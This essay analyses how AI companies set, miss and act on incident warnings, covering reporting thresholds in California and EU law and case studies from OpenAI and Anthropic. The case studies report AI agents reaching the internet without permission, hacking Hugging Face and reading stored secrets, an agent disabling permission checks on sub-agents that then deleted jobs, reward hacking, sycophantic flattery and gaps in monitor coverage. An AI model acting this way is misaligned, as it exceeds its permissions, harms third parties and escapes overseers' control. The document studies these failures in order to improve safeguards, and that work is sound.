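A commercial motive does not make a warning false. People should have more confidence in a warning if there is evidence from someone who gains nothing from it, such as a government tester, and some sign that the company gave something up to be cautious. OpenAI delayed Astra and warned customers that it would sometimes stop their work, which makes the product less appealing. But four weeks is a short delay, and the announcement could have served as both a warning and an advertisement. Readers can assess the warning without settling the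 question of motive by checking whether outsiders confirmed the claimed ability and whether the restrictions matched it.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did badly by this standard. Outsiders could not test the full model at the time, so they had to either trust the company or suspect it of hype.

### Ways to keep alarms believable

Graded alerts let a company respond to weak evidence without treating it as an emergency. Nurses in the 2017 hospital study responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, which suggests that people can save their effort for the most serious alarms if they can recognise them. In the 2015 study, by contrast, most alarms sent the nurse a text message containing only the room number and the word "monitor". An AI monitoring team would do better with an alert that names the suspected breach and gives the estimated probability that it is real.

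Graded warnings may help less when people decide at the first warning. Most of Breznitz's volunteers who protected themselves did so immediately, so later warnings could add little. Companies should therefore attach a clear action to the lowest warning level and use few levels.

The experimental evidence is stronger for stating probabilities, which helped LeClerc's players more than removing false alarms did. When players received the chance of frost alongside advice at the 20 percent threshold, their compliance score rose from 1.11 to 1.20. The average expected cost of their decisions was $71 a night above the best possible result, compared with $130 for players who saw only the advice. Trust also appeared to rise, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

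Giving people a probability may backfire for rare disasters. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of frost was between about 17 and 23 percent, salting the roads was worthwhile, but people who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe could also sound reassuring. Companies should give the probability along with the recommended action and the size of the possible loss. They should also give a range, because their estimates are far less reliable than a frost forecast.

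The evidence is mixed on whether publishing the reasons for an alarm helps restore credibility. LeClerc told some players how the computer produced its advice and that following it would benefit them in the long run, but this made no difference. LeClerc also reviews research which found that people tolerate false alarms better when they can recognise the cause. A specific explanation, such as "the filter misclassified a vaccine protocol as a weapon recipe", may therefore help more than a general account of how carefully the company designed its filter. Detailed reasons also let experts check the alarm, even if most users never read them.

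The remaining remedy is to tell people afterwards how the alarm turned out. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the American public that a tornado warning was false, or why. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, false alarms brought more relief and gratitude but no more anger. In addition, 58 percent of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. People may overestimate their patience when they answer such questions, but the answers give companies little reason to fear admitting that an alarm was false.

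For a model like Astra, a useful account would appear on a date fixed in advance, perhaps six months after the alarm. It would report whether later tests confirmed the ability, what misuse the safeguards blocked, and how much legitimate work they interrupted. It would also give the cost of the delay and any change to the threshold. No experiment has shown that such accounts restore trust in AI companies, but they would give people better evidence than headlines for judging the next alarm.

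## Harms that stay below every incident threshold

Some harms never set off an alarm, so a company's reports on how its alarms turned out can't include them. Incident rules usually depend on how bad a single event was, and these harms come from a very large number of small events.

Suppose a government requires AI companies to report any incident that costs its victims more than $1 million. In one year, criminals use a company's model to clone voices and trick people into sending money, and a gang uses the same model to break into one firm.

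| | Break-in | Voice-cloning scams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 1 | 300,000 |
| Average loss per event | $1.5 million | $400 |
| Total loss | $1.5 million | $120 million |
| Must the company report it? | Yes | No |

The scams cost 80 times as much as the break-in, but the company has to report only the break-in. If the threshold were low enough to catch a typical scam, officials would receive hundreds of thousands of reports a year, far more than they could read.

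An aggregation rule would work better. The company would add up the losses from cases with the same cause over, say, 30 days and compare the total with the threshold. At about 820 scams a day, the total would pass $1 million a little after the third day. Such a rule needs limits on what counts as the same cause and how far back to count. Without a time limit, even a fault that cost customers $300 a day would pass the threshold within ten years.

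### Eight criteria and ten incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether incident rules catch what they should. It presents a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. Assessors apply the framework's eight criteria in order.

| Criterion | Question |
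|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together. |
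| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Do countries have to cooperate to contain it? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means they need not respond. An incident that meets the third criterion qualifies as "escalate" even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Most other incidents qualify only if they are severe and spread across borders.

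The team worked through each incident as in a security tabletop exercise. They asked whether the framework would have escalated it, under which criterion, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
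| 2. Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, including minors | Escalate |
| 3. Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| 4. Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of mental health crises, with reports of deaths | Escalate |
| 5. A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
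| 6. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| 7. The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| 8. OpenAI allegedly did not tell authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| 9. Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| 10. A network of over 280 websites seeded chatbots' training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate |

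Five incidents escalated, two produced alerts and three led to no response. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and a military exclusion covered the targeting systems. In the school shooting, the AI might have provided a warning but was not a cause.

The framework worked best for incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI contribution, such as the espionage campaign. The sexualised images and the mental health crises were harder to assess because nobody can tell from one image or conversation whether the harm would have happened without AI. The assessors therefore had to group these cases under the fourth criterion.

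Gomez and colleagues report that both groups then escalated because of their severity, although neither group reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining scores. On a strict reading, both might have ended as alerts, so the assessors' judgment seems to have made up for a gap in the criteria.

Gomez and colleagues were also testing their own framework on incidents they had chosen. No independent panel had decided beforehand which incidents deserved escalation, so the results cannot show how often the framework misses dangers or raises false alarms. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different conclusions. Anyone can check their criticism of existing laws, because it comes from comparing the legal texts with the framework.

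### Data, definitions and triggers

The exercise is more convincing as an explanation of why incident rules fail. A trigger depends on definitions of harm, which people can apply only with the right data. For mental health crises, the developer has the conversations and the hospital has the medical records, but either one rarely has both. Even if the two shared their data, they would have to agree on what counts as harm and how to grade it before anyone could set a threshold.

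Gomez and colleagues argue that when some harms lack definitions, people write triggers for the harms that are already defined. Deaths and property damage get thresholds because they are easy to count, while manipulation and emotional dependence get none, even though a developer may have a lot of data about them.

The developer is often the only one who can see a danger early, and it has the least reason to report it, which is an argument for compulsory reporting. Sharing data between developers would also reveal some patterns that no single company could notice, but it would miss others. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them instead.

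### Waiting for confirmed harm

Developers often do not have to report a danger until it has hurt someone. California's Senate Bill 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| What happens | Harm needed before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
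| A "catastrophic risk" comes about | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply to only one of the four kinds of incident, and a single injury is enough for two of the others. Gomez and colleagues write that property damage also counts after a theft of weights, but only death and bodily injury appear in the enacted text.

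The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes to the bill that addressed opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from filing, and officials from reading, reports about events that cause no harm. The limit makes little sense for stolen model weights, though, because the developer may discover the theft within days and never learn what the thief did with them. Public health rules, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

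The EU AI Act also mostly counts incidents only after harm has occurred, but it sets no minimum number of victims. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an incident is serious if it leads to one death or to serious harm to one person's health. Serious damage to property or the environment also counts, as does serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights counts even if it injures no one.

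The Act goes further by covering "widespread infringement", which Gomez and colleagues do not discuss. This is unlawful conduct that has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives companies two days to report it, but only for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring. The obligations for these systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

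General-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, which matters more for chatbots. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice have 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health once they know their model was involved, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must also search news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Searching these sources helps with the missing data, but journalists will hear about a death much sooner than about thousands of people slowly becoming more isolated.

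### Judging each incident alone

Senate Bill 53 counts deaths, injuries and damage from "a single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 victims but covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Lawmakers lowered the number to 50 and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have covered a long series of connected cases.

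Restoring those words would still leave out most psychological harm. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction, models that evade control, and cyberattacks or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that strengthened the delusions of ten thousand people would probably not fit any of these categories.

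In the EU, the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three member states can count as a widespread infringement. Gomez and colleagues' claim that existing frameworks assess incidents one at a time is therefore a little too broad. But the conduct has to be illegal, and the two-day reporting duty covers only high-risk systems.

Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick notes that the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban doesn't require anyone to count the images or grade their severity. This approach works for a harm that lawmakers can describe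 precisely, but they would find it much harder to define the point at which a sympathetic answer encourages a delusion.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause. The thresholds for a major incident include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10 percent of users, disruption lasting over 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and losses above €100,000. If one software fault locks 30,000 clients of a large bank out of their accounts on Monday, 40,000 others on Wednesday and 45,000 more on Friday, no single failure passes the client threshold, but the combined total of 115,000 does.

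A bank can usually trace such failures to one piece of software. But if two users' delusions grow while they talk to the same chatbot, the common cause might be a faulty update, the model's tendency to agree with people, or both users being isolated and awake in the middle of the night. Gomez and colleagues allow for technical, capability-related and contextual causes, with different time windows. If two competing companies' chatbots share a flaw, someone also has to combine the companies' data.

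### Legal wording that staff cannot test

Some thresholds are too vague for anyone to apply quickly. Under the EU definition, an employee who notices that a model gives worse advice to members of one ethnic group would have to judge whether this infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". That requires knowing which obligations apply, what breaches them and which data would prove a breach. "Serious harm to a person's health" is clearer, but developers have no agreed way to measure how serious a harm is.

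California's figures are easy to understand, but a wide range of harms falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but kills or seriously injures fewer than 50 people and does less than $1 billion in damage. They consider DORA's thresholds a middle course because those thresholds are measurable and low enough to cover events that actually happen.

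Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable stand-ins for vague legal terms before an incident occurs. A company might treat every credible report of a hospital admission linked to its chatbot as serious harm unless evidence shows otherwise. This rule would produce some false alarms, but staff could apply it the same day without waiting for a lawyer.

### Harms with no beginning or end

Better wording and aggregation help only when there are incidents to count. A standing condition is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event marking its start. Two companies have published figures that give some idea of the scale, though neither is a direct count of people harmed by AI.

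In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*), so the estimate amounts to roughly 560,000 people. Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thoughts in this figure, but OpenAI gave a separate estimate of 0.15 percent for users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a group that overlaps with the first.

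The estimate covers users who appeared to be in crisis, whether or not ChatGPT contributed. Any population this large will include people in crisis, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting such rare cases has to tolerate some false positives. If it wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 users, about 240,000 of the 560,000 users counted would be errors.

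Anthropic's figure comes closer to measuring what the AI does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models screened the conversations and rated those that remained, so researchers did not have to read them. The models rated 0.076 percent of conversations as having severe "reality distortion potential", meaning, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In some of these conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them.

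"Potential" means that the conversation could distort someone's beliefs, not that it did. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048 percent of conversations. They consider this a likely minimum, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so, and others never realise that anything went wrong.

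The two headline figures, 0.07 and 0.076 percent, are not comparable. OpenAI measured the share of users in a week who showed signs of illness, whereas Anthropic measured the share of conversations in which the assistant might mislead people. The choice of unit alone makes a large difference. If each person has ten conversations a week, 0.076 percent of conversations could involve as few as 0.076 percent of users, if all ten of each affected person's conversations are bad, or as many as 0.76 percent, if each bad conversation involves a different person.

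It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. Gomez and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as showing a rise between late 2024 and late 2025. That rise appears in a separate set of conversations, where users had chosen to give feedback, and it covers moderate as well as severe cases. Sharma and colleagues do not know the cause, which might be a change in who gives feedback. They also found that users gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Waiting for complaints would therefore miss much of the problem, and training models to win users' approval could make it worse.

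A harm like this is always present and always crosses borders, so an event-based trigger that responds to its presence would never switch off, and people would learn to ignore it. But without a trigger, hundreds of thousands of people might be affected every week and nobody would have to respond.

### Watching for an abnormal change

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which resembles how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud losses every month and does not treat each stolen card as an emergency. It measures its usual losses, decides how much variation to accept, and investigates when losses exceed that range.

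For AI, developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously before setting tolerances. So far, the published figures are single snapshots. Say a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and over several months an average of 7 in every 10,000 show signs of a crisis each week. The company decides to act if the rate exceeds 8 per 10,000 in any week or averages more than 7.5 over four weeks. After an update, the weekly rates are 7.6, 7.8, 7.7 and 7.9. None exceeds 8, but the average is 7.75, so the company has to investigate. That is about 7,500 more people a week, all of whom a rule based on single incidents would have missed.

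With this many users, chance alone would move the weekly count of 70,000 by only a few hundred people, so the tolerance mainly has to allow for holidays, alarming news, changes in who uses the product and changes in the detector. Changes in the detector could easily hide a real trend, and OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A company could address this by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations for a few months.

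The company should also measure how often its model responds badly. The share of users in crisis could rise because a chatbot is harming people, or because it has become good at helping them and attracts more of them. The rate of bad responses would distinguish these two cases, and the company has far more control over that rate. Measuring it is difficult because the clinicians who advised OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable.

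The total number of people affected also matters. If the number of users doubles while the rate stays at 7 in 10,000, twice as many people are in trouble, even though the rate is still within its tolerance.

### When a harmful level becomes the baseline

A trigger that responds only to abnormal change uses the level of harm when measurement began as its baseline. If a chatbot harmed the same number of people every week, the trigger would never fire.

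A baseline set too early can make a high failure rate look normal. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent, compared with the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025. By that estimate, a baseline set in August would have been almost three times the rate OpenAI achieved by October.

Regularly updating the baseline can make this worse. If a company resets it each year to the latest average and tolerates a 10 percent rise, the rate could go from 7 to 13.6 in 10,000 over seven years without triggering an alarm. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers who set their own baselines will also set different ones, and nobody will examine the differences. A company that starts with a bad record would have the easiest target to meet.

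The best protection is a fixed ceiling alongside the baseline. The Bank of England requires financial firms to set "impact tolerances", which mark the point where disruption to a service becomes intolerable, however common such disruption is. Gomez and colleagues also propose fixed thresholds for particular harms, but put more weight on abnormal change. For a harm that is already widespread, the ceiling seems more important. The baseline would then be used to detect sudden deterioration. The company could lower it after each improvement but would need outside approval to raise it.

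Regulators could set a ceiling on the rate of bad responses to users in crisis, based on the lowest rate that any comparable product has achieved, and tighten it as products improve. This avoids two problems with limiting the number of users in crisis. Such a limit would be hard to justify, because nobody knows how many there would be without the chatbot, and a company could meet it by turning troubled people away.

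California has not yet decided how officials should sort the incident information they receive. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect such early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Senate Bill 53's yearly review of definitions, which starts by January 2027, covers only which models and developers fall under the law, so the legislature would have to take up any widening of the definition of an incident separately.

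## Warnings that were missed or not acted on

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic missed or dismissed a danger even though the company had made a relevant promise and had some procedure for keeping it. A lower threshold is the obvious remedy for only the first case. Changing the definition of a reportable incident would not help when staff see a warning and set it aside, or when the warning never reaches anyone.

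| Case | Main cause | Time involved |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was too high | Eight months from the ban to the attack |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts could not block a release | About five days in use |
| Anthropic's missing classifiers | Staff assumed that a safeguard was working | Eleven months without the safeguard |
| Hugging Face break-in | Monitoring depended on a mistaken estimate of ability | About two months from the first signs to the main attack |

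### A threshold set too high: Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI has committed to acting on threats to human life while protecting its users' privacy. In 2025 it would refer a user to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to Newsday.

In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose chats described gun violence. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police. Some thought the chats showed a real intent to hurt people, and several urged senior leaders to alert the police, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice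 president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). A referral would have given the police a report of violent chats eight months earlier, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack. That would have depended on what else the police knew and what the law allowed them to do.

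The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found her second account only after her name became public. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a Mother Jones article alleging that ChatGPT gave her advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If that is right and the advice came after the ban, the failure to spot the second account may have mattered as much as the decision about the police.

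OpenAI had started to loosen its criteria before the shooting, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers may now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She did not mention whether the company had reviewed the accounts it declined to refer under the old ones, which would be a sensible step after any such change.

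OpenAI's official wording has barely changed. *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the evidence that reviewers will accept has changed. The word "imminent" remains a problem, because an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. A reviewer who took the word literally in June 2025 could have applied the rule correctly and still not referred the account.

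A looser standard means reporting many more people who would never have hurt anyone. In an invented example, reviewers examine 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the users go on to attack somebody.

| Standard | People referred to the police | Future attackers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1 |
| Flexible | 1,000 | 4 |

The flexible standard reports three more future attackers to the police, along with 947 other people. If the police stop one in three of the attackers they hear about, those 950 extra reports prevent one more attack. Many people would accept that trade to prevent a mass shooting, but some of the 947 would be novelists or teenagers showing off, and others would be in a mental health crisis that a police visit could make worse. Users who know that their chats may reach the police may also stop talking about violent thoughts, so the chatbot could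 not direct them to help. CGTN (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge the company wanted to avoid the unintended effects of overly broad referrals.

Public pressure now favours more referrals to the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting them, according to DW. In September 2026 British Columbia announced a lawsuit in California against the company over its failure to report the threats. The province's attorney general gave the reasons in a statement reproduced in Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). She has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). If a company can be sued or prosecuted for a missed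 referral but faces no penalty for a needless one, it has good reason to refer almost everybody.

### Evidence without standing: the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave discourage sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them to please them. But in April 2025, its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also had experienced staff chat with each new version in what it called "vibe checks", and it ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried a new version so the company could see how they liked it.

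Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these doubts, but launched it because of the users' reactions.

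The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. It encouraged impulsive actions, fuelled anger and endorsed people's doubts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time. That figure is an upper limit on the number of people exposed but a poor measure of harm, since someone who asked for a recipe would have noticed hardly anything, while someone deciding whether to stop taking medication might have received dangerous encouragement.

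The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that people like, so the finding that people liked them added little. Only the expert testers noticed signs of a problem. OpenAI went with the automated and A/B test results over the testers' concerns, which Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake.

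The testers' doubts were vague, but a delay would have done little harm. If releasing a bad update does ten times as much harm as delaying a good one by a week, and a week is long enough to find the problem, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem is above about 9 percent (1/11). Shared unease among several experienced testers could easily justify an estimate that high.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Testers' opinions now carry some weight, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly. Giving every tester a veto would go too far, because someone will dislike almost any change. It would be enough for two or three objections to trigger a short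 delay and a test designed around the complaint. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots who could have helped design such a test.

### A safeguard assumed to be working: Anthropic's classifiers

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it promised that classifiers would block dangerous biological exchanges as they happened. Anthropic exempted some users from these classifiers, and it also accidentally exempted the contractors who rate and test its models.

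From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker.

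Anthropic took this risk by accident. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone looking for alarms from these platforms would have found none, and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

But the lack of alarms was itself suspicious. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output. A working filter would probably have flagged many of the same conversations, so red-teaming alone should have produced about one alarm a day.

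The gap closed in April 2026, but neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports how staff first noticed it. That month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable.

Staff read the remaining 62 flagged transcripts and 30 from red-teaming, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 screened the transcripts. Staff could measure that by hiding known dangerous conversations among the transcripts and counting how many it caught. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help much less. Even if staff read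 3,000 and all were harmless, the rate of bad exchanges could still be 1 in 1,000, or 133,000 out of 133 million.

Anthropic also thinks real harm is very unlikely because most of the conversations were short, while building a weapon takes sustained help. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less convinced, because someone stuck on one step may need only one good answer.

The discovery led Anthropic to raise its published February 2026 rating of the risk that its models would help produce known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The filters were still off when the company made the original assessment, which it now admits "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

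The August report contains a similar case, which ai.rud.is describes. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

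A stricter threshold would not have helped in either case, because there was no measurement to compare with it. The remedy is to test the safeguard itself. Every day, an automatic check could try each route into the model with a request that the classifier must block, and alert staff if the request got through or left no record. This check would probably have exposed the missing classifiers within a day, if the contractors' platforms had been on the list of routes.

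### Monitoring that depended on a mistaken estimate: Hugging Face

OpenAI's framework ties its safeguards to what each model can do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 text, a High rating for cybersecurity requires security controls. Large-scale use of a High-rated model inside the company probably also requires safeguards in case the model acts against its developers' intentions. Testing a research model might not count as large-scale use.

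In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

In May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating through a channel not intended for that purpose, and in some cases reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the same channel. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises these details from OpenAI's technical report. The main attack began on 8 July, eleven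 days after the alert, and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data. They also reached the systems of other outside organisations and broke into OpenAI's own, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI attributes all this to the models' attempts to complete cybersecurity tests. It found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, so the behaviour that staff saw in May may have been growing stronger.

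The arrangement was circular because OpenAI monitored most closely the work it considered riskiest, and a model it underestimated would not look risky. Monitoring is one of the best ways to discover that a model is more capable than expected, but here the company used it only after reaching that conclusion in other ways.

The on-call staff had an alert and could have stopped the test, so missing coverage was only part of the problem. The low estimate may also explain their decision not to stop it. Someone who believes that a model can do little with internet access would see such an alert as untidy behaviour that can wait. OpenAI now acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

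The day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" of the framework put the models at the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models involved.

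OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and is rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The new monitoring rule still depends on an estimate of capability, because OpenAI requires monitoring of training and tests that involve tools only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could reduce this dependence by also monitoring some of the work of models it believes to be weaker.

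A monitor has to check enough traffic to catch misbehavior. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its monitors checked only 0.2 percent of a broad category of internal traffic in which models use tools. At that rate, a model would have to misbehave in about 350 exchanges for the monitor to have a 50 percent chance of checking at least one of them.

### How many similar signals came to nothing?

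People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone reading about the June 2025 chats today already knows about the shooting, but the reviewers had only the chats and an unknown number of other accounts that also looked alarming. Judging their decision fairly requires knowing how many of those other users did nothing violent, and O'Leary's letter doesn't include a count of similar accounts.

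Objections that staff raised at the time are better evidence than later criticism, because the staff did not know the outcome. But journalists learned of those objections because of the shooting. If employees had urged leaders to call the police about forty other users who turned out to be harmless, few people would have heard about it. The same applies to the GPT-4o testers, whose doubts about earlier updates might have proved unfounded.

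OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if testers had been uneasy about every one, delaying each by a week would have added only five weeks in total, so the company could have tolerated many false alarms. Police referrals are different because each mistaken referral affects a member of the public, who cannot easily undo it.

Anthropic offers a rare count of signals like those at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, the company searched its past tests and found 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three on which a model hacked a real website, as thezvi notes. Taken individually, almost all of these occasions were harmless, with about one hack for every 47,000. Stopping a test whenever a model had unintended access would therefore nearly always have been unnecessary.

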